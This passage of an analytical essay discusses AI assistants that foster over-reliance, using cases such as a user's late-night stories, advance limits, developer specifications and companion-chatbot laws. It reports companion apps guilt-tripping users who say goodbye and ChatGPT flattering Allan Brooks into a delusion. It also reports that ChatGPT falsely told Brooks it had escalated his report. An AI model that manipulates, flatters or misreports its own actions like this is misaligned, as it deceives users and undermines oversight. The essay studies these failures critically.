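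The case of Allan Brooks shows how much depends on the response to early doubts. Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, came to believe in 2025 that he and ChatGPT had invented a new mathematics that could break encryption. According to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), a report by the US radio network NPR, he was sceptical at first and pointed out that he hadn't finished high school. ChatGPT answered that this gave him a unique perspective. A counsellor would have asked him to say more about that doubt, and an honest mathematician would have told him it was justified.

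Brooks contacted government authorities in two countries and began to doubt his claims when nobody replied. He then took them to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which eventually told him they were impossible. A second opinion from a system that wasn't part of the conversation is easy to get, and an assistant could suggest one to Graham. But Brooks felt deep shame and had suicidal thoughts after he learned the truth. An assistant that corrects someone after weeks of agreement should take its share of the blame, as the assistant does in its reply to Graham, and ask who else the person can talk to.

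Most closed beliefs can't be checked against a number. With Daniel, the assistant can only say that the emails don't show what Priya intended, and that it shouldn't have called the first one deliberate. In saying so, the assistant still disagrees with Daniel, who believes the emails do show her intent.

### Helping without steering

In motivational interviewing, a counsellor steers the conversation by asking for more whenever a client mentions cutting down on drinking and letting his remarks in favour of drinking pass. A client in a clinic knows why he is there, but Ruth came for a story, so the assistant should tell her why it is asking. It could say, "You said last week that you wanted to be asleep by midnight, and it's been later than that most nights."

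A useful test is whether the approach would still work if Ruth could read the instructions behind it. An open question would, but curt replies after midnight, meant to make her lose interest, would not, because she would know the coldness was put on and would ask the assistant to stop. If she didn't know, the replies might also hurt her. Pretended warmth fails the test too. "I've been lying awake worrying about you" is false, and it gives her a new reason to stay and reassure the assistant. The assistant can express the same concern truthfully by saying, "You've told me twice that you're exhausted."

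### When users say goodbye

Some companion apps try to keep users talking when they say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. They repeated this 200 times on each of six apps and coded the replies. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so companion apps evidently don't have to use these tactics.

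The replies fell into six groups. About a third of the manipulative ones suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others claimed that the companion would suffer, pressed the user to answer a question, hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, described physically holding the user back, or ignored the goodbye. UBC Engineering's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* reports that a Character.AI pop-up similarly warned people deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love we shared".

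De Freitas and colleagues next tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with a companion named Jessie for fifteen minutes and then had to say goodbye. When Jessie simply wished them well, on average they stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When Jessie replied, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing," they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. With the other four tactics, they stayed between 42 and 63 seconds.

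The increase looks large partly because the baseline was low. People sent an average of 0.23 messages after an ordinary goodbye, so at least 77% sent none. Even the most effective tactic kept people chatting for less than another minute and a half, and they had only just met Jessie. Curiosity, not enjoyment, explained why people stayed when Jessie hinted at having more to say. Enjoyment didn't explain it for the other tactics either, and anger led people to write more with every tactic. Among 250 people who replied to a manipulative farewell, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One replied "You take care of yourself too" to a companion that had begged not to be left alone.

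In a further experiment, manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticize it to others, and needy or coercive language had the strongest effect. That might discourage companies from using the crudest tactics, but probably not the most effective one, which is to exploit fear of missing out. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are poor at noticing this kind of manipulation. Ruth's cliffhangers also rely on fear of missing out, and she has never complained about them.

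The research also suggests a simple remedy, which is to let users leave when they say they want to. In three sets of chatbot conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a goodbye, but among the longest conversations more than half did, so heavy users often announce that they want to stop. When Ruth types "last one, then bed", the assistant can finish the story, say good night and ask nothing further.

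### Break reminders

People who don't say goodbye might need a prompt to stop. In August 2025, OpenAI began showing ChatGPT users gentle reminders to take a break during long sessions. 9to5Mac (2025) quotes the company's promise to keep adjusting them until they "feel natural and helpful". It also reports that OpenAI measures success by return visits, not time spent in a session. A reminder would do well by that measure if Ruth went to bed at one and came back the next night.

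Session length may also be the wrong trigger for a reminder. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a survey of young adults, found that how often people used a chatbot, and how their use had changed over time, seemed to indicate dependence better than session length. A reminder based on length would interrupt a programmer who spends a long afternoon debugging and miss someone who opens forty short chats a day.

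There is little direct evidence on whether such reminders work. Niagara Launcher's *Usage Breaker Results* reports a survey that the maker of a phone app ran among its own users. The app interrupts people when they open distracting apps. About 75% gave it at least 3 out of 6 for making them more aware of their habits, but the median perceived change in unwanted use was zero. A company's survey of its own customers normally flatters the product, so the zero is more believable than the 75%. Awareness could still help Ruth if it leads her to set a limit.

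Another kind of reminder tells users that the chatbot isn't human. In Karpas's report, Michal Luria, who studies people's relationships with computers, says that very few users think it is, and that knowing it isn't doesn't change how they respond. Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher quoted in University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, argues that people confide in chatbots precisely because chatbots aren't human and won't judge them. She and her colleagues warn that the reminder could distress people who already feel sad that their companion isn't a person. This argument draws on related research rather than a trial of reminders, but it suggests that a reminder of the time would help Ruth more than a reminder that the chatbot isn't human.

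### Sending people to other people

A reminder is no substitute for company or a second opinion, so an assistant should also know when to suggest talking to another person. For Ruth, a month into her habit, that person is probably her sister. Someone who has repeatedly tried and failed to stop may need more than a relative's support, and someone who seems to be losing touch with reality needs to see a clinician soon.

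Brooks helped found the Human Line, a support group of about 200 people who are recovering from chatbot-related delusions or have a relative with them. They meet on Discord and hold weekly audio calls. One moderator, James, had spent $900 on a computer to free a chatbot that he believed was alive. He stopped when he read about Brooks in a newspaper and recognized his own story. He told NPR that people in the group disagree with him and take time to reply, which ChatGPT did not do.

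The moderators say the group doesn't replace therapy. It can also be painful for relatives, because some people who have recently come out of a delusion still speak of their chatbot with reverence. The group is also tiny compared with the number of people who might need it. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which at 800 million users would be 560,000 people. If an assistant sent even 1% of them to the Human Line, the group's membership would grow nearly thirtyfold.

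Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous is a larger fellowship for compulsive use, modelled on Alcoholics Anonymous. It began in 2017 and had thousands of members by 2023, according to Knopf (2023), in *Technology addiction*. Its guide, *Recovering from AI Addiction*, describes free daily online meetings and suggests trying six before deciding. Members choose what to give up. Some avoid chatbots entirely, while others use them only for work. The guide also encourages professional help. It treats AI addiction as an established disease, which researchers dispute, so an assistant should present the group as a place where people with similar troubles meet and leave the diagnosis out.

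A referral can also feel like a dismissal. The assistant can soften it by offering a next step, such as helping Ruth write to her sister, and by staying available for everything else.

### Alice's request

The fellowship asks newcomers whether they have ever set limits on their AI use and then broken them. One way to keep such a limit is to have someone else enforce it. Carroll's Alice, whose assistant learned to soothe her health worries, had first asked it to do this. In Carroll and colleagues' opening example, she has health problems and tells the assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food.

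Alice's first instruction was an advance limit, a restriction a person asks for now and means to hold against their own later requests. She foresaw the second request and said what to do about it, so the assistant doesn't have to guess what her earlier self wanted. The limit is worthless if the assistant gives in at once, but if it never gives in, she loses the right to change her mind about her dinner.

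Psychiatrists have debated such arrangements for decades under the name of Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. Some people with bipolar disorder write directives asking doctors to treat them during a future manic episode even if they refuse, and Dutch law gives these directives force. When Gergel and colleagues (2021) surveyed people with bipolar disorder in the UK, 82% of the 565 who explained their view were in favour, mostly because illness distorts their thinking in ways they have learned to expect. On this argument, the directive protects a decision the person made while well from the effects of her illness.

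Opponents reply that the woman refusing treatment today also has a will, that she may have learned something since she signed the directive, and that doctors may invoke it when she is merely angry with them. The usual answer is that the directive applies only once she has lost decision-making capacity. That answer doesn't work for Alice, because she wants a burger and nothing suggests that she lacks the capacity to decide whether to have one. The justification for an advance limit on an ordinary craving has to be her earlier consent and how little the limit restricts her.

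Addiction care offers closer parallels. A drinker who takes the drug disulfiram will become violently ill if he drinks, and the effect can last for up to two weeks after the last dose. He can stop taking it whenever he likes, but he then has to wait before he can drink safely. The economist Thomas Schelling described a harsher scheme at a cocaine clinic in Denver. Patients wrote a letter confessing their addiction, which a doctor might address to the medical licensing board, and the clinic mailed it if they failed a drug test. The threat may have kept some people off cocaine, but a doctor who relapsed could also lose his career, and a limit on bedtime stories shouldn't carry a penalty like that.

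### What happens when people limit themselves

Many gamblers have tried self-binding by banning themselves from casinos and betting sites. In a 2014 review of bans from gambling venues, the psychologist Sally Gainsbury found that people who signed up generally gambled less and felt better. But only a small share of problem gamblers enrolled, and many of those who did got back into the venues or gambled elsewhere. People who enrol have already decided to change, so some would have improved without the ban.

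GAMSTOP, a British scheme that covers all licensed gambling sites at once, partly blocks the second route. People choose a period from six months to five years and can't end it early. After the period expires, they have to ask for access and wait a day. Ruth's assistant can't match that coverage because it controls only itself.

Better evidence comes from *Digital Addiction* (2022), a phone experiment in which the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave a randomly chosen group of Americans an app that let them set their own daily time limits. Nobody paid them to use the limits, but their time on social media and similar apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. The economists' estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use depends on their model, but the 22-minute reduction is a direct result. It shows that many people want a limit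 enough to set one and that a mild limit can work.

An assistant could offer something similar. Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* describes a Drexel University team's call for personalized limits and usage tracking in companion apps. Such a limit has to be enforced outside the conversation. The teenagers in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) described boundaries that didn't reliably stop the chatbot from continuing. If Ruth only tells the assistant in a chat to refuse stories after half past eleven, the model may lose track of the instruction, or she may persuade it to ignore the instruction. An app setting that the model can't change during a conversation avoids both problems.

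### How far ahead users must look to steer a system

Ruth may not need a formal limit, since she could teach the system what she wants by turning down suggestions she doesn't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates how much foresight this would take.

In this model, a user's deliberate side decides whether to start something, and her impulsive side decides how long it lasts. The system offers whatever it expects to hold her longest. Suppose it can offer Ruth a thriller, which is worth r_a to her, or a calm story, which is worth a larger amount r_b but holds her for less time. If users like her are too few to shift what the system offers by default, she has to refuse thrillers until it learns. This is worth her while only if

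τ > r_b / (r_b − r_a)

where τ (tau) is her horizon, roughly the number of interactions she takes into account.

Suppose a thriller is worth 8 to her and a calm story 10. If she refuses a thriller, she gives up 8 tonight and gains 2 each time afterwards, so refusing is worthwhile only if she looks more than 10/2 = 5 stories ahead, counting tonight's. If the thriller were worth 9.5, she would have to look more than 20 ahead. Someone who doesn't look that far ahead takes the thriller every time, and the system keeps offering it. Steering is therefore hardest when the tempting option is nearly as good as the better one.

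Shirali shows that a small, deliberately tiresome signal can help, such as an extra button for "less like this". If pressing it costs c, and the calm story lasts a fraction q as long as the thriller, the condition becomes

τ > (r_b − q·r_a + c) / (r_b − r_a)

With q at 0.5 and c at 1, Ruth now has to look only (10 − 4 + 1)/2 = 3.5 stories ahead. The button lets her show what she wants while still accepting some thrillers, so she gives up less to teach the system.

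The model assumes that users know what each option is worth to them and that their decision to start is fully rational, though a craving undermines that rationality. Even with these favorable assumptions, some users are unable to steer. With an advance limit, Ruth needs foresight only once, at a time she chooses, instead of every night with the app open.

### Terms for an advance limit

The assistant should settle the terms of a limit when the user asks for it. Alice's instruction left out what counted as "unhealthy", how long the rule would last and how she could withdraw it. If she has diabetes and her blood sugar drops dangerously low, she may need a sugary drink at once, and her rule would forbid it.

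Narrow limits prevent most such accidents. "No burgers or fried chicken on weekdays" is easier to apply than "nothing unhealthy", and "no new story after half past eleven" leaves Ruth free to ask about a rash or a tax form at midnight. Narrow limits also leave the assistant less to interpret, so it has fewer chances to substitute its own idea of a good life for hers.

The limit should expire after two weeks. That gives Ruth time to find out how she feels after sleeping properly, and a bad rule would do little damage in that time. When the limit ends, the assistant can ask whether she wants another two weeks. It shouldn't renew the limit without asking, since her circumstances may have changed, as the widower's did.

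Before then, she should be able to cancel, but the cancellation should not take effect until the next morning. The discounting example from the discussion of consent shows why an hour's delay would be too short. At midnight an immediate story seemed worth 4 to Ruth, and feeling rested at eight seemed worth about 3.3. If she had to wait an hour, the story would seem worth only 4/1.25 = 3.2, so she would choose bed. But if she stayed up anyway, at one o'clock the story would be immediate again and seem worth 4, while the rest, now seven hours away, would seem worth 10/2.75 ≈ 3.6. She would take the story, having lost an extra hour of sleep. With a delay until morning, she would gain nothing by waiting up.

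A delay until morning won't work for Alice's dinner, but half an hour may be enough for her to cook something else. If she never agreed to a delay, the assistant has no authority to impose one. It should remind her what she asked for and why, ask whether she wants to make an exception, and accept her answer. It can then offer to set proper terms for next time.

Users sometimes need a faster way to lift a limit. If Ruth's father is in hospital and she can't sleep, a story at two in the morning may be the kindest thing the assistant can offer. She should be able to lift the limit for one night by typing a sentence about what has changed, without the assistant questioning her reason. She could lie, but she could also get around the limit by opening another app, and having to write the sentence will stop her on some of the nights when nothing has happened. If she lifts the limit four nights in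 a row, the assistant can ask the next afternoon whether half past eleven was the right time to choose.

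## What developers and laws require

Most users will never set an advance limit, so how the assistant responds to them at midnight depends on how the developer trained it and what the law requires of the developer. Several large AI companies now publish documents on how their models should behave, and a few governments have written rules for companion chatbots.

### Anthropic's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic trains the models on it. The document mostly explains aims and leaves Claude to judge how to apply them. Askell and colleagues worry that rigid rules could have side effects. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help when someone mentions feelings might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person.

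Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because he does them good, not out of compulsion. Claude should therefore avoid encouraging heavy use or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". For example, a programmer who asks for code may not want a lesson in writing it, so relying on Claude is fine unless he has said he wants to improve or Claude can reasonably infer that the reliance is bad for him. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too.

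This standard is close to approval on reflection and shares its difficulty. Ruth's answer may depend on when she reflects and what the assistant has already told her.

According to the document, Claude should also give weight to a user's long-term flourishing while respecting her right to decide things within her own life. Her bedtime is surely one of those things. Askell and colleagues treat flattery, isolation and enabling unhealthy patterns as corrosive, and paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful. Claude therefore has to judge whether telling one more story at half past midnight would be enabling or whether declining would be paternalistic.

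They are firmer about openness, and rule out quietly making Ruth's stories duller. If Claude decides to give less than its best help, it should make that clear, though it needn't always explain why.

Honesty matters most for Daniel, who thinks his colleague Priya is plotting against him. Claude should basically never lie, even with white lies that many people consider kind. If Daniel asks whether Priya left him off the email on purpose, Claude can't say yes to please him. But Chandra and colleagues' simulation suggests that truthful answers can still mislead him if they favour the facts he likes. The instruction to avoid sycophancy therefore has to cover which facts Claude chooses to mention.

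### OpenAI's Model Spec

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. Models should stay faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open about what they do, support human agency, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

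*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), contains the passage closest to Ruth's problem. In it, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", because it fails people in the cases they didn't foresee. OpenAI also warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think longer, and it can then raise the point. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide "as a decision the ...".

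That last condition separates GPT from Christiano's approval-directed agent, which predicts the overseer's considered rating and acts on it. OpenAI wants GPT to use the same prediction to decide when to ask. If GPT predicts that Ruth would regret another story, it has a reason to mention her sleep, but she still decides. This seems the better design when the prediction is unreliable, as it would be if GPT's only information about her came from bedtime stories.

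OpenAI gives a reason for this restraint in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. If the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale.

Some protections depend on what the user wants at the time. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protecting. If a rule about Ruth's sleep were a default, she could switch it off while tired.

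Daniel could similarly ask GPT for the strongest case that Priya is plotting. GPT should approach questions objectively and shouldn't slant an answer because it guesses the user would like that, but users can explicitly ask it to take a side, as debating students often do. By October 2025, OpenAI had made it an explicit aim that models avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs. Arguing a case on request isn't quite affirming it, but Daniel may not notice the difference. GPT would do better to label the result as one side of the argument and add what that side leaves out.

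The updated Spec also covers how GPT should use memories and past chats. According to Mowshowitz's summary, GPT should work this information in silently or naturally where it can. That suits a remembered nut allergy but not Ruth's late nights, because she couldn't object if GPT silently shortened her stories.

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. One of OpenAI's examples is a user who might regret sending an angry email. Almost anyone would suggest waiting, and sending an email is a single act with a clear moment for that suggestion, unlike Ruth's month.

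### Where the two would treat Ruth differently

The entries in this table are inferences from the general principles.

| What happens | Claude | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth asks for a story at half past midnight | Probably tells it | Probably tells it |
| She asks again after typing "last one, then bed" | Can infer that the reliance isn't in her interest, and let that affect how it helps | Can remind her what she typed, then follows her answer |
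| She says "stop mentioning my sleep" | Probably stops, but still gives her well-being some weight | Probably stops, because she has changed a default |
| An app built on the model calls for a cliffhanger in every chapter | Has to judge whether this is a reasonable product decision or a way to foster excessive use | Probably complies, if no firm limit forbids it |

On most nights Ruth would notice no difference between Claude and GPT. Anthropic and OpenAI both favour her present choice, adjusted for a guess about what she would think after reflecting. Anthropic gives Claude more room to act on that guess, so Claude would help her more than GPT would if the guess is good, but would be more likely to patronize someone like the widower if it is bad.

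Nie and colleagues described how Meta trained its chat characters for engagement, an aim Anthropic disclaims. In November 2025, Character.AI, a companion app, stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. The ban doesn't require judging individual users, but it excludes teenagers who were fine and doesn't help Ruth.

### Tests for reliance and sycophancy

These documents describe the companies' aims. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude may fall short of the constitution. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published specifications, found significant gaps and cited OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update as an example.

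Since October 2025, OpenAI has included emotional reliance in the standard safety tests it runs before releasing a model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to ChatGPT's default model. The update led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of what OpenAI wanted. These figures are OpenAI's own and are for a model that has since been replaced.

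The advocacy group Common Sense Media got less favourable results in October 2026 when it tested ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections that OpenAI had introduced in August. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that the chatbot failed in five key areas.

A high score on separate conversations can still leave many failures over a month. OpenAI's updated GPT-5 replied suitably in 97% of its difficult test conversations about emotional reliance. Suppose a user has one such conversation every night and each has an independent 3% chance of going wrong. The chance of at least one bad response in thirty nights is

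1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.60

Most users don't have a conversation that hard every night, so 60% is too high for them. But failures may not be independent, since Mehta and colleagues found that a chatbot that had endorsed a delusion tended to keep doing so.

Ruth's case is harder to test because each response may be acceptable on its own. Each chapter competently answers a polite request, so a grader who saw one chapter at a time could pass all of them. The harm comes from the late hour, the cliffhangers and the number of nights. A test would have to simulate weeks of use by a person who gets tired, and the simulated users tried so far don't value an assistant's friendliness as much as real people do.

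Developers can also check past conversations. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Steven Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of ChatGPT's conversations with Allan Brooks, the recruiter who thought he had found a new mathematics. OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. Because the tools assessed the chatbot's messages, a developer could have found the problem without deciding whether Brooks was ill.

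Adler also writes that when Brooks asked ChatGPT to report the episode to OpenAI, it falsely claimed that it was escalating the conversation for internal review and that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag. Users need a way to report an assistant outside the chat, and the assistant should tell them where to find it.

### Rules for companion chatbots

California's Senate Bill 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, and excludes those used only for tasks such as customer service. Operators must tell users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, and from July 2027 they must report each year on how often they refer users to crisis services. If an operator knows that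 a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. People harmed by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual damages, whichever is greater.

An earlier version of the bill came much closer to addressing Ruth's problem. It would have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators dropped this requirement before passing the bill.

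New York's law on AI companions took effect on November 5, 2025. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts and to remind users, including adults, every three hours that the chatbot isn't human. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

China's internet regulator went further in draft rules on human-like AI services, published in December 2025. The draft would bar companies from making it a design goal to replace people's social lives or induce dependence. Companies would have to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, and intervene when someone showed extreme emotion or addiction. The service would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave promptly when they asked to. Final rules often differ from a draft, so a developer needs to check the text in force.

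Suppose Ruth, an adult, chats without a break from half past ten until a quarter past one. The Chinese draft would require a reminder at half past twelve. New York's law would require one at the start, but she would stop fifteen minutes before the next was due. California's would require no break reminder because she is an adult. Splitting the evening into shorter chats could avoid the timed reminders, and there is little evidence that such reminders change behaviour.

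The American laws are most specific about suicide and about mistaking a chatbot for a person. Neither Ruth nor Daniel is suicidal, and both know what they are talking to. Of these three measures, only the Chinese draft would make a company look for dependence in adults and act on it.

### What British gambling firms must do

Britain already imposes a duty of that kind on online gambling operators. Under the Gambling Commission's licence conditions, an operator must identify customers at risk of harm, act, and evaluate whether its action worked. It must watch for signs including how much customers spend, how their spending changes, how long they gamble and whether they use tools such as deposit limits. Its response can range from sending a message to refusing further service.

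When the signs of harm are strong, the operator must stop marketing to the customer and block new bonus offers. It must also have automated systems that act promptly on strong signs. A person must review each case, and the customer must be able to contest the decision.

Some of this would work well for an assistant. If a developer stopped sending notifications and subscription offers to users who show strong signs of compulsive use, a night-shift nurse flagged by mistake would lose almost nothing. If the developer took stronger measures, the right to contest the decision would help her.

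Identifying people at risk would transfer less well. A gambling operator has an exact record of the harm it is looking for, because customers lose their money on its own site. Ruth's assistant has no record of her sleep, and Daniel's has no record of the friends he has dropped. A developer would have to infer these harms from what users type, or ask them. Refusing service is also a bigger step for an assistant than for a betting site, because people use assistants for necessary tasks such as tax returns.

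### The states' lawsuits

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their state courts under consumer protection laws that don't mention chatbots.

Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it. They allege that it can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage users to harm themselves or others. They also accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about safety and failing to disclose known risks. The suits seek damages, civil penalties and orders to change how ChatGPT works. Some also seek limits on developing self-improving AI unless the company can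 show that the AI is aligned with human values.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and safeguards suited to a user's age, and conceded that no system can be perfect. It also wants states to write rules for the whole industry rather than for one company. Most of these measures protect minors, so they do less to address the claim that an agreeable design misleads adults.

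No court has ruled on these allegations. Florida sued OpenAI in June, British Columbia sued in September, and the company faces dozens of private suits. The reporter Marc Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the eight states sued after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

The allegation about design resembles what Williams and colleagues found in simulations, where training on approval taught a model to flatter the users who rewarded it. A court would still need evidence of what OpenAI intended or knew. OpenAI's own account of the GPT-4o update will probably matter, since the company described users' ratings as a likely cause of the flattery. The claim about disclosure is weak as a remedy, because a company could answer it with a clearer warning and leave the product unchanged. Cheng and colleagues found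 that telling people their advice came from an AI did little to reduce the effect of flattery.

### Surveillance and paternalism

A law requiring developers to detect dependence would also require them to monitor users. To comply, a developer would have to keep records over weeks, infer moods from private conversations and attach a label such as "dependent" to an account. The hypothetical detector described earlier wrongly flagged 490 of every 10,000 people. At that rate, a service with 100 million users would wrongly flag 4.9 million. A company facing fines for missed cases would also have reason to flag more people and to restrict adults who only wanted a story.

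People who favour such duties can reply that companies already keep logs of what users do, and some use them to predict who will write again within ten minutes. If a company were forbidden to check those logs for signs of harm, it could still check them for signs of engagement. Voluntary tools also miss many of the people who need them, since only a small share of problem gamblers sign up for bans from gambling venues. And Ruth's present approval is weak evidence that the product serves her, so a government that protected only her freedom to keep using it would also be protecting whatever influences led her to keep using it.

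Both sides are partly right, because these duties differ in how much they require a company to know. A company can follow a rule against guilt-tripping people who say goodbye without knowing anything about them. Regulators could enforce it without seeing real conversations, since De Freitas and colleagues measured this tactic by having a model play the user. The same is true of restrictions on late-night notifications and on rewards at unpredictable intervals, which California's legislators decided not to restrict. The case for these rules is strong, and the surveillance objection barely applies to them.

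Checking the assistant's messages for flattery, as Adler did with Brooks's transcripts, is more intrusive because software has to process private conversations. But developers can use the results to correct the model without labeling anyone's account.

A duty to assess each adult's dependence is much harder to justify. It makes most sense where missing a case could be fatal. For a habit like Ruth's, a law could instead require companies to offer every user a record of their own late nights and a limit that conversation with the model can't change. She could ignore both, as many gamblers do, but she wouldn't have to wonder who else was reading about her sleep.
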